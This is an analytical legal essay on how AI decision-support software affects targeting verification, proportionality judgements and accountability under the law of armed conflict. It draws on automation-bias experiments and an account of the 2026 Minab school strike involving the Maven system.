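In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, they did so in 67 per cent. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 per cent for first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answer in 68 per cent of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65 per cent when the machine displayed its answer in a text box. An army is therefore unlikely to prevent such deference just by having its software display advice as plain text.

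The researchers did not design the task to resemble real target identification, and it tested memory more than skill in reading images. Some deference was also understandable, because the participants were unsure and could not check the answer. On average, the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although they had no evidence for this. Staff at a headquarters could make the same mistake and trust untested software as if it had been tested.

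An earlier experiment suggested that knowing a little about AI can be worse than knowing nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an adviser. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI slightly distrusted it, while those with a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience.

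In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

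The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed to check the advice. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

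Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6 per cent). It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public changed their answers about equally often for tested and untested advisers.

These results are encouraging for armies, but they do not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered for the study and took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They also worked without the fatigue and danger of combat. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45 per cent of trials, which may reflect distrust of the AI, confidence in their own first answers, or both.

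The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. In targeting, if the software has not marked a building as a clinic, an officer might make such an error by assuming that it is not one.

### What might reduce the bias

None of these experiments tested a remedy on soldiers deciding whether to attack. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures had reduced overreliance in an experiment about planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone simulation gave their own answer before the robot gave its answer, and they still usually changed theirs when the two differed. Answering first may not be enough if people cannot check which answer is right.

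The cadets and the public in the aircraft experiment could check what they saw against a guide, and both groups followed wrong advice far less often than the people in the drone simulation. The tasks and participants differed too much to prove that the guide made the difference, but the result fits the earlier finding from the maze experiments that people rely less on a wrong answer when they can easily check it. For the village classifier, showing a second camera angle beside the flagged image would probably help more than a general warning to stay alert.

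A system's good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has just approved fifty correct flags has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Wolf's suggestions include choosing suitable operators, training them to recognise the wrong flags that a biased system tends to produce, and giving them reasonable working hours and enough time for each target.

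### Speed and the case for slowing down

Suppose the system produces 585 flags a day and ten analysts each work twelve hours. They have about twelve minutes per flag, so they cannot apply the half-hour check to all of them. If the number of flags doubles, they have about six minutes. The checks become weaker even though nobody ordered the analysts to skip anything.

Zhou and Greipl warn that an officer under such pressure may act as a "human rubber stamp", approving an attack because of the output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also say that speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort human oversight. Drawing on reports about Israeli operations, they argue that software involved in selecting and nominating targets may limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions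 with legal consequences.

Militaries reply that delay also kills people. A rocket launcher can fire and move within minutes, and the people it threatens may be civilians. Information can also become less reliable during the wait, since a house that was empty at noon may hold a family by two o'clock. An army that checks every target slowly while its enemy acts quickly may lose soldiers and territory without protecting anyone.

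This argument for speed is good when the target is a launcher about to fire, but poor when it is a building that has served as a headquarters for a month. For fixed targets, an army can use the software to search quickly and still take time to verify the results. Checking each of the original 10,000 people or objects for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, whereas checking only the 585 flags for half an hour each takes about 290, a saving of 94 per cent. Cutting each check to 20 seconds would save almost all of those 290 hours, but about 149 wrong flags would then pass the check instead of 25.

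A commander can also limit how many flags enter the queue each day and require an independent source for certain attacks, such as those on homes. Some targets will escape during the delay. Staff also need to look again briefly just before firing, because even a careful earlier check may be out of date by then.

### A tested system in tested conditions

Suppose the unit is using the same version of the village classifier that testers examined in March, over open farmland in clear summer weather. The commander knows its false positive rate and can reasonably use its flags to decide where to send a drone. Whether a flag could justify an attack depends on the base rate. If one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, 85 per cent of the flags are wrong, and no reasonable commander would attack on a flag alone. Near an armoured column, where half the vehicles might be tanks, about 5 per cent are wrong.

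Lawyers could disagree about whether the commander may attack the column without a second look. On a strict reading of "everything feasible", the staff must look again whenever they safely can, however good the software's record. Under Wolf's approach, the benefit of another check falls as wrong flags become rarer, so a smaller military burden can outweigh it. But even at 95 per cent, one flag in twenty is wrong, and a second look that takes two minutes and puts nobody in danger is hard to call infeasible.

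A commander may also be unreasonable to ignore a system that performs well. The law of targeting does not oblige anyone to attack, so a commander who disregards a correct flag on a tank may lose a military opportunity but does not break the rules on protecting civilians. Disregarding a warning about civilians, however, may break those rules. If tests have shown that the software finds people whom analysts overlook, and it marks three figures behind the tank, a commander who fires without looking at them has not made the reasonable use of available information that the Galić judgment requires.

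It is less clear whether a commander must switch such a system on. West's rule would require this where feasible, but Wolf's approach would not always. On either view, a supplier's accuracy figure is not enough to make leaving the system off unreasonable, because it does not show that staff make fewer errors when they use it.

Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* disaster to show that rejecting a correct output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Wood instead blames overconfidence in the same system, so researchers still disagree about whether the crew trusted its equipment too much or too little.

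### The same system outside the tested conditions

If the unit moves to a city in winter, the best available estimate of the classifier's false positive rate is the 23 per cent measured in snow, on only 100 images. At that rate, if the classifier still found 90 of the 100 targets among 10,000 vehicles, it would also wrongly flag 2,277 vehicles, and fewer than 4 per cent of all its flags would be correct.

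Even if the human checks caught the same share of errors as before, a smaller share of the flags that passed them would also be correct. After the plausibility check, 11 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, compared with 35 per cent in summer. After the independent check, 42 per cent would be correct instead of 77, and checking all the flags would take almost 1,200 hours. The city may also contain vehicles and decoys that the snow images did not include, so the real results could be worse.

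A reasonable commander could still use the flags to decide where to look, while giving them almost no weight as evidence. The staff would have to establish that a vehicle is a lawful target from other sources strong enough to justify the attack without the flag. If the wrong flags take up so much time that analysts neglect better sources, the commander should switch the classifier off until someone has tested it there.

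Lawyers may disagree about whether using the system in the city itself breaches the law. On a strict view, an army that relies on software of unknown accuracy has already failed in its duty of constant care. On a more permissive view, the army's compliance depends on whether its staff verify each target before they attack it. Wolf warns that using a method with an extremely high rate of wrong flags may amount to an indiscriminate attack if people do not correct them.

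The permissive view is reasonable as long as officers respond to a flag only by taking another look, but it is much harder to defend if the flag makes them more willing to accept weak evidence from elsewhere.

### When the software and a human source disagree

Suppose the classifier labels a vehicle in a field in the village as a tank, with a score of 84 per cent, and a farmer phones to say that a crew is drilling a well there. The staff should ask what each source could observe, and when. The farmer may have stood next to the drill, whereas the classifier has no label for drilling rigs. But the farmer might be lying or talking about a different field.

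Suppose a human source reports on all 585 flagged vehicles, is right 80 per cent of the time about both tanks and civilian vehicles, and makes mistakes independently of the software. The source will confirm the flags on 72 real targets and 99 civilian vehicles, so only 42 per cent of the confirmed flags are correct. It will reject the flags on 18 real targets and 396 civilian vehicles, so only about 4 per cent of the rejected flags are correct. A contradiction from a fairly reliable source is therefore a strong reason to hold the attack, while agreement may still leave too much doubt. If the source is repeating what someone saw on the software's screen, its agreement provides no further evidence that the vehicle is a target.

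A reasonable commander would look again, perhaps using a drone to view the target from the side, and would not choose whichever source permits the attack. If nobody can look again, the decision depends on how much doubt remains, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. A vague call from a stranger might stop it under the wording of Article 50 but not under the British test of "substantial doubt". A detailed report from someone with a good record should stop it under either.

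Conversely, an informant might report fighters in a house where the software detects only a family. The software's output only has to raise a real doubt about the occupants' status, not prove that they are civilians, so evidence far too weak to justify an attack can be enough to delay one.

Headquarters should decide in advance who may stop an attack when sources conflict. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the 2003 Patriot accidents involved both an error in an automated aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Under such a practice, crews are inclined to follow the machine before comparing any evidence.

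### No time for a second source

Suppose the software flags a vehicle two kilometres from a patrol in open country as a tank, and the patrol's commander believes it may fire within a minute. A second drone would take ten minutes to arrive, so using one to check the flag is not feasible. The lack of time excuses the commander from making this check but does not make the flag more reliable.

The commander still has to use whatever other evidence is available. If the vehicle has already fired a shell at the patrol, that is much stronger evidence than the software's label. If the flag is the only evidence and just 15 per cent of flags in the area are correct, the vehicle is probably civilian and the commander must not attack it. The patrol can take cover, lay smoke or withdraw. If testers have found that about 95 per cent of the software's flags near the enemy column are correct in these conditions,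 attacking without a second look may be reasonable.

Lawyers disagree about how much the danger to soldiers should count. Some would read the British declaration's words on protecting the troops as permission to act on weaker evidence. Others would say danger limits which checks are feasible but does not reduce the certainty required. The first view makes sense within limits, but without them it would allow soldiers to attack any civilian vehicle that frightened them.

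Sometimes an army creates the time pressure itself. If a headquarters has planned 200 strikes by evening, its staff may have no time to check a second source. Because Wolf counts delay as a military burden, he would give the pace of operations some weight. But an army could make almost any check infeasible by planning enough strikes. It fits the duty to verify better to count urgency caused by the enemy or by danger to people, and to postpone strikes when the army's own schedule is the only obstacle.

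### Estimates of civilian harm

Even when the target is certain, the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Software might estimate that a strike on a building will kill two civilians, with a plausible range of zero to twelve, based on the weapon's blast, the building's construction, the time of day and the number of phones nearby.

An estimate of two civilian deaths may be an average that matches no possible outcome. If there is a five in six chance that no civilians are in a building and a one in six chance that twelve people have gathered there for a meal, all of whom would die, the average is two. The estimate for another building might also be two because a caretaker and his wife sleep there every night. A commander who sees only the number would treat both buildings alike, although they call for different precautions. Staff can watch the first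 building and wait until any guests have left. Waiting for an empty night would not help the couple, but striking by day or using a smaller weapon might.

Additional Protocol I refers to harm that "may be expected" but does not specify which figure a commander should use. For the first building, the most likely number of deaths is zero, the average is two and the worst plausible number is twelve. A one in six chance of twelve deaths is too large to ignore, so a reasonable commander would consider it as well as the average.

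Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the harm is excessive, because it does not measure the military advantage of the strike. Two deaths might be acceptable if the strike destroys a command post that is directing an offensive, but excessive if it destroys one parked lorry. The estimate may also leave out people who are wounded or who die later because the strike cut off their water. It also rests on the assumption that the target is lawful. If 77 per cent of the flags that passed the checks are correct, there is also a 23 per cent chance that the intended target is a civilian.

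Dorsey warns that such numbers can displace the legal and ethical judgement that proportionality requires. She sees AI as the latest step in a trend of turning these judgements into thresholds and models. One of her examples is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which US commanders needed higher approval. Software can produce estimates faster and for many more strikes. A commander might then approve an attack because two expected deaths fall below a limit of five, without asking whether destroying this target is worth two lives. People also tend to keep their own estimates close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

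Defenders of such estimates can reply that a cut-off value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Even without software, commanders form an expectation of civilian deaths, often from less information. If the software shows that twelve people may be inside, it may save their lives. Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help prevent violations of the law.

This argument for making estimates is convincing, but it does not justify every way of displaying them. A screen that shows only "2" beside a green light makes it easy to approve the strike. If the screen shows the full range and notes that nobody has observed the building since morning, the commander can see what the staff still need to find out.

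Some legal scholars object more fundamentally to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. They argue that it finds patterns in past data, while the law requires a judgement about the particular attack from someone who understands its context and the value of human life. They have fewer objections to software that only supplies information, but warn that its errors, biases and choice of information can still influence the commander's reasoning.

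One reply is that people also reason from past cases, and that current language models can process detailed reports about a particular attack and produce arguments for and against it. Such a model might flag a market that opens at nine and that nobody had considered. This weakens the claim that software cannot deal with context.

Recommendations on proportionality pose a harder problem because testers cannot check them the way they check a classifier. They can find out whether a vehicle was a tank, but no similar fact settles whether two deaths were excessive. They can only count how often the software agrees with people, who may disagree with one another. A commander can use such a recommendation as a reminder of what to consider, but cannot rely on it as they could on a classifier with a measured error rate.

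People may be more wary of moral advice from a machine than of a numerical estimate. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical military decisions, found that participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority. None of those it advised described following it blindly, though their written reasons may not match what influenced them. If officers react the same way, they may question software's judgment that a strike is proportionate but accept its estimate of two deaths as fact.

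Zhou and Greipl see more promise in using AI for tasks with clearer goals, such as comparing weapons by the civilian harm they would cause or mapping how buildings depend on shared infrastructure. For the building where people may be eating, software could compare several weapons and times of attack while the staff watch the door. If the staff count the guests as they leave, the commander can ask for a new estimate and then decide whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

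## Judging the decision afterwards

Suppose the commander in the village approves an attack on the vehicle that scored 84 per cent, and a patrol later finds the wreck of a drilling rig. The output was wrong, but the decision may still have been lawful under the reasonable commander standard. An investigator has to find out what the commander knew, or could reasonably have learned, before the attack.

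### Rebuilding what the commander knew

A useful record would contain entries like these invented ones.

| Record | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | "Tank, 84%", on screen at 14:05 | What the commander saw |
| Version and settings | Classifier from March, usual threshold | Whether the test results applied |
| Input | Two frames from one drone, taken at 14:03 | Whether the image was recent and clear |
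| Known error rates | 5 per cent false positive rate; about 15 per cent of flags on this road correct | How much weight the flag deserved |
| Checks | One analyst looked at the same frames for 20 seconds | Whether anyone used independent evidence |
| Time and alternatives | Approved at 14:11; second drone ten minutes away; no troops nearby | Whether another check was feasible |

This record counts heavily against the commander. A flag on this road was far more likely to be wrong than right, the analyst used the same images as the software, and waiting ten minutes would have endangered nobody. If the last entry were instead a report that the vehicle had just fired at a patrol, the same attack might have been reasonable.

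Investigators need to see what the commander saw on the screen, because a language model's summary may have left out how uncertain the classifier was. They also need the version of the software that was running at the time.

An approval log shows when someone approved a target, but not whether they thought about it. Interviews can provide some of the missing information, although people remember their doubts differently once they know what they hit. A one-line reason written at the time of approval would be better evidence.

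In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a later review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. A writer in War on the Rocks fears that armies will lose this way of learning if software nominates targets in a way nobody can trace. That is right about the nomination itself, but investigators can still examine what people did after the software flagged a target, even without knowing why it was flagged.

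The same writer divides a day by the 1,000 strikes reported for the start of the Iran war and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent nearly half an hour on a target, and staff may have prepared many targets weeks earlier. An investigator needs to know how long people spent on the particular target.

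It is sometimes unclear whether a strike involved AI at all. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Yet the United States has reportedly said that it could not determine whether its forces used AI in strikes in Iraq that year. Both statements can be true if the software helped with the campaign as a whole and nobody recorded which targets it helped to find. In that case, an investigator cannot assess whether relying on it for a given strike was reasonable.

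### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Suppose 100 commanders each attack a vehicle only because the system flagged it as a tank, in places where 15 per cent of flags are correct. About 15 of them destroy a tank, but they were lucky and decided just as badly as the other 85. Another 100 commanders each attack a flagged vehicle near an armoured column, where 95 per cent of flags are correct and no further check is feasible. About five of them hit a civilian vehicle, though all 100 may have decided reasonably.

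An army that investigates only civilian deaths will miss commanders who made bad decisions but were lucky, and they may teach their method to others. To find those decisions, it also has to review a random sample of its successful strikes.

How much a discovered error changes what is reasonable next time depends on the error. If testers predicted that five flags in a hundred would be wrong, one more wrong flag is no surprise. A new kind of error matters far more. Suppose an attack goes wrong because a database entry was years out of date. The staff then check 60 old entries and find that six of the sites, or 10 per cent, have changed use. The plausible range for old entries in general is about 5 to 20 per cent. If 300 targets on the current list rest on old entries, around 30 of them are probably wrong. Checking all 300 at half an hour each would take 150 hours, or about five hours for each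 mistaken target found. A commander who might have thought such a check pointless before the sample would find it very hard to defend skipping it now.

Other commanders also need to be told about the error. If a headquarters learns of a fault and fails to warn its units, a unit that repeats the mistake may have acted reasonably while the headquarters did not.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

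The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of how well anyone can judge such decisions. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but that much of this work took several minutes with Maven. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes General Michael Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, as saying that the command had built a system to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours.

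Several sources told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes a larger role, in which Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that people still make the lethal decisions. Admiral Cooper, who now heads Central Command, had already written the same.

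If Claude drafted legal justifications, a file may contain a fluent argument that a target is lawful even though no lawyer or commander ever reasoned that way. The draft is evidence only of what the officer could have read, so investigators would need edits, questions or notes in the officer's own words to show what the officer thought.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Los Angeles Times reported that two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

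The site's civilian use was publicly visible. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base by 2016, and that the school had its own entrances by 2017 and painted play areas by 2018. The school also had a website.

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces had carried out the strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the administration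 has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Much of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to reporters. They said the outdated database entry described earlier went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, and that the demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to settle on targets. Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site. Such a review was not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

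These officials know the investigation from inside, but they may have reasons to stress some causes over others. They describe a building with an outdated label, whereas the UN mission concluded that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, but the duty to verify would have required staff to confirm the building's current use under the officials' account and the commander's presence under the mission's.

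Whether AI played a part in the attack depends on what counts as playing a part. There is fairly good evidence that the target passed through Maven, but The New Indian Express is right that the published reporting does not show software choosing the school independently. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained. Former military officials cited by Military Times concluded that humans, not AI, were to blame. That explains how the error began, but is a much weaker explanation of why nobody corrected it. If officers skipped a check because they thought Maven had already done it, the software contributed to the attack even though it worked exactly as its supplier intended.

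No published evidence shows that Claude handled this target. It is also unclear whether software raised the site's ranking, what the approving officer saw on the screen and how long anyone looked at it.

### The state's responsibility

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the strike broke the law. They deal with accountability separately in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. The separation is useful because a state can break the law of armed conflict without any individual committing a crime.

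*Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) explains that a state is responsible for the use of autonomous weapons if the conduct breaches an international obligation and is legally the state's own. The same rules cover decision support. The second condition is easy to meet when a state's own forces fire the missile. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, so it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a program or the company that sold it.

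The breach is also easier to prove than a crime, because nobody has to show intent. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A claimant would point to the satellite images and the website, and ask why nobody had checked them. The United States could reply that striking a thousand targets in one day left too little time to check them all, but it had helped to choose the date of the strikes.

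Being unable to explain the system's recommendation does little to weaken this kind of case. If staff could have discovered the children by looking, it does not matter why Maven recommended the school. A change to the system since the decision may matter more, because the state could claim that the old version had performed well in tests, and only the state holds the records of those tests. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let the injured state rely more freely on inference where the other state had exclusive control of the territory. A court could extend that reasoning to exclusive control of computer logs, though that would be new.

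Finding a court to hear a case against a state is harder than showing that the state broke the law, because the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent. Governments sometimes pay compensation without a court ruling. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

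### The commander's intent, recklessness or mistake

To convict a commander, a prosecutor has to prove what the commander intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have known the relevant facts, and must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read "would follow" as requiring near certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excuses the accused if it means that they lacked the required intent or knowledge.

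The ICTY used a lower standard for attacks on civilians. In Galić, the trial judges held that acting "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. If the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

The commander in the village would probably not be convicted under the Rome Statute if he honestly believed that the rig was a tank, however careless that belief was. Under the ICTY's approach, the result depends on whether he knew the risk. He was arguably reckless if he had read that only 15 per cent of flags on that road were correct and attacked anyway, but probably only negligent if nobody had told him and he never asked.

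The UN mission found that the United States had known of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object at Minab and had acted recklessly. That might meet the ICTY's standard, but probably not Article 30's. The mission also classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. This is questionable because the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, though an attacker who does not bother to find out what a building is has arguably not directed the attack at a military objective. Lawyers soon criticised the mission's reasoning, including in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

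A criminal court would face a further difficulty because it would have to try individuals rather than the United States. One analyst reportedly noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. Someone else put the site on a list, and another officer approved it. Even if they collectively knew enough to establish recklessness, each may have known too little to be reckless.

Software that cannot explain its outputs usually helps the defence, because an officer can say that the system seemed reliable and showed no reasoning to question. If the supplier has since altered the software, the prosecutor may be unable to show how often the version the officer used was wrong. But an officer who knew that nobody had tested that version also knew that the risk was unmeasured, and a court could treat that knowledge as awareness of a risk.

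In the earlier example, 91 per cent of the flags that passed two checks were correct. Each attack on such a flag will probably hit a lawful target, but over 100 independent attacks the chance of hitting at least one civilian or civilian object is above 99.9 per cent. One can argue that the officer who approved the whole programme knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events, and that dividing a campaign into single strikes hides a known result. The opposing argument is that every army knows some of its attacks will rest on mistakes, and criminal law has never treated that general knowledge as intent to attack civilians. The second argument fits current law better, but it becomes less convincing as the error rate rises, and it fails if officers keep using a system they know is mostly wrong.

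Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so any trial of an American would most likely be a US court-martial. US military law can punish negligence, for example as dereliction of duty. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

### Superiors and "digital subordinates"

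Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for a crime committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished. The ICTY required slightly more knowledge, holding in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, that a superior must at least have had information that gave reason to suspect crimes.

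Decision-support software can produce information that warns a commander of a fault. If a general reads a weekly report showing that analysts take 20 seconds to approve each flagged target and that many of the dead were civil defence workers, he has been warned. A later update weakens that warning as evidence, because he can say he expected the new version to fix the fault. Prosecutors would then need a record of what he asked about the update and what his staff told him.

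Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there was no crime, and the superior cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" whose commanders are responsible for what they do. Those commanders would include developers, procurement officers and operators.

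Their proposal addresses a real problem, but it stretches the doctrine of superior responsibility a long way. Software cannot intend anything, so it cannot commit the crime for which the superior is supposed to answer. The procurement officer who bought it may have no control over how a unit uses it two years later. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. It would be simpler to ask whether the general personally ordered attacks while aware of the danger, or broke a clear duty to have the system tested.

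### Suppliers

Lawyers have also begun to examine whether people who provide AI targeting systems could be liable, as in the ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026). The ICC can try individuals but not companies. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime, including by providing the means for it, if they act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A supplier who merely wants to sell software will rarely have that purpose. Article 25 also covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose.

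Other courts have convicted suppliers because they knew their products were being used to commit crimes. In 1946 a British military court condemned Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, after concluding that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. A company whose product helps with thousands of attacks, most of them perhaps lawful, is in a very different position. It would come closer to liability if its engineers learned that a unit was using the software to attack civilians and kept improving it for that purpose.

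Scharf and Bazzy suggest extending accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Read literally, the proposal could cover nearly anyone who shortens a check, so it would need a threshold, such as a serious and known risk of unlawful attacks.

Civil claims face other obstacles. US courts protect a military contractor from many claims over faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it alone knew about. A contractor that hid a known error rate could therefore lose this protection, but only if the injured person can find out about the error rate.

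In the Minab case, two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often expect more of such tools than the contract promises. Palantir staff at Central Command's headquarters keep the software running. Nothing published shows that they knew officers were relying on Maven to catch outdated entries. If they knew and said nothing, the company's position would be much weaker, at least morally.

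### Whether there is a gap in responsibility

Those who see a responsibility gap argue that AI lets everyone involved blame someone else. The officer trusted the software, the engineer met the specification, and the general relied on both. Civilians may die through a chain of careless acts without anyone having the knowledge that a war crime requires.

The opposing view is that AI has changed nothing essential. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. People have also escaped criminal liability for terrible mistakes that did not involve AI. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital but prosecuted none, on the ground that they had not known it was a hospital. The review of the Kabul strike found no breach of the law. On this view, international criminal law is designed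 to leave honest mistakes to state responsibility and military discipline.

The gap is older than AI, but AI can widen it by dividing knowledge among more people and giving each of them a plausible reason to rely on the others. Some scholars propose strict liability, under which a person is guilty regardless of what they knew, but that would punish the commander near the armoured column who made every feasible check. It would be fairer to give named people specific duties before any attack, such as testing each version, keeping the logs and passing on known errors, and to discipline those who neglect them. An investigator would not need to know why the software flagged a rig to prove that someone failed to keep a log.

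A commander who has seen an AI system's high error rate is easier to convict than one who has not, so officers may prefer not to measure it. Making it an offence not to measure the error rate would remove that incentive.

### Who gets to see the record

Even a complete record is of little use to the public while an army keeps it secret. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that this law is not suited to providing the legal clarity people want immediately after an attack kills civilians. That is a good reason for patience in the first weeks, but it does not explain a delay of many months.

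The Pentagon began its full investigation of Minab in March 2026, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on and appears not to have published the report since.

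In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. On 16 September witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon's inspector general, who reviewed its civilian-harm measures in May, can demand internal records, although the defense secretary may block some inquiries on national security grounds.

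A House draft of the annual defence bill would give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft would also seek to force the release of reports on other cases of civilian harm. The House deadline has a loophole, because it starts only when the Pentagon calls its investigation complete. Neither draft can recover information that nobody recorded, which may include how Maven ranked the school and how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike.
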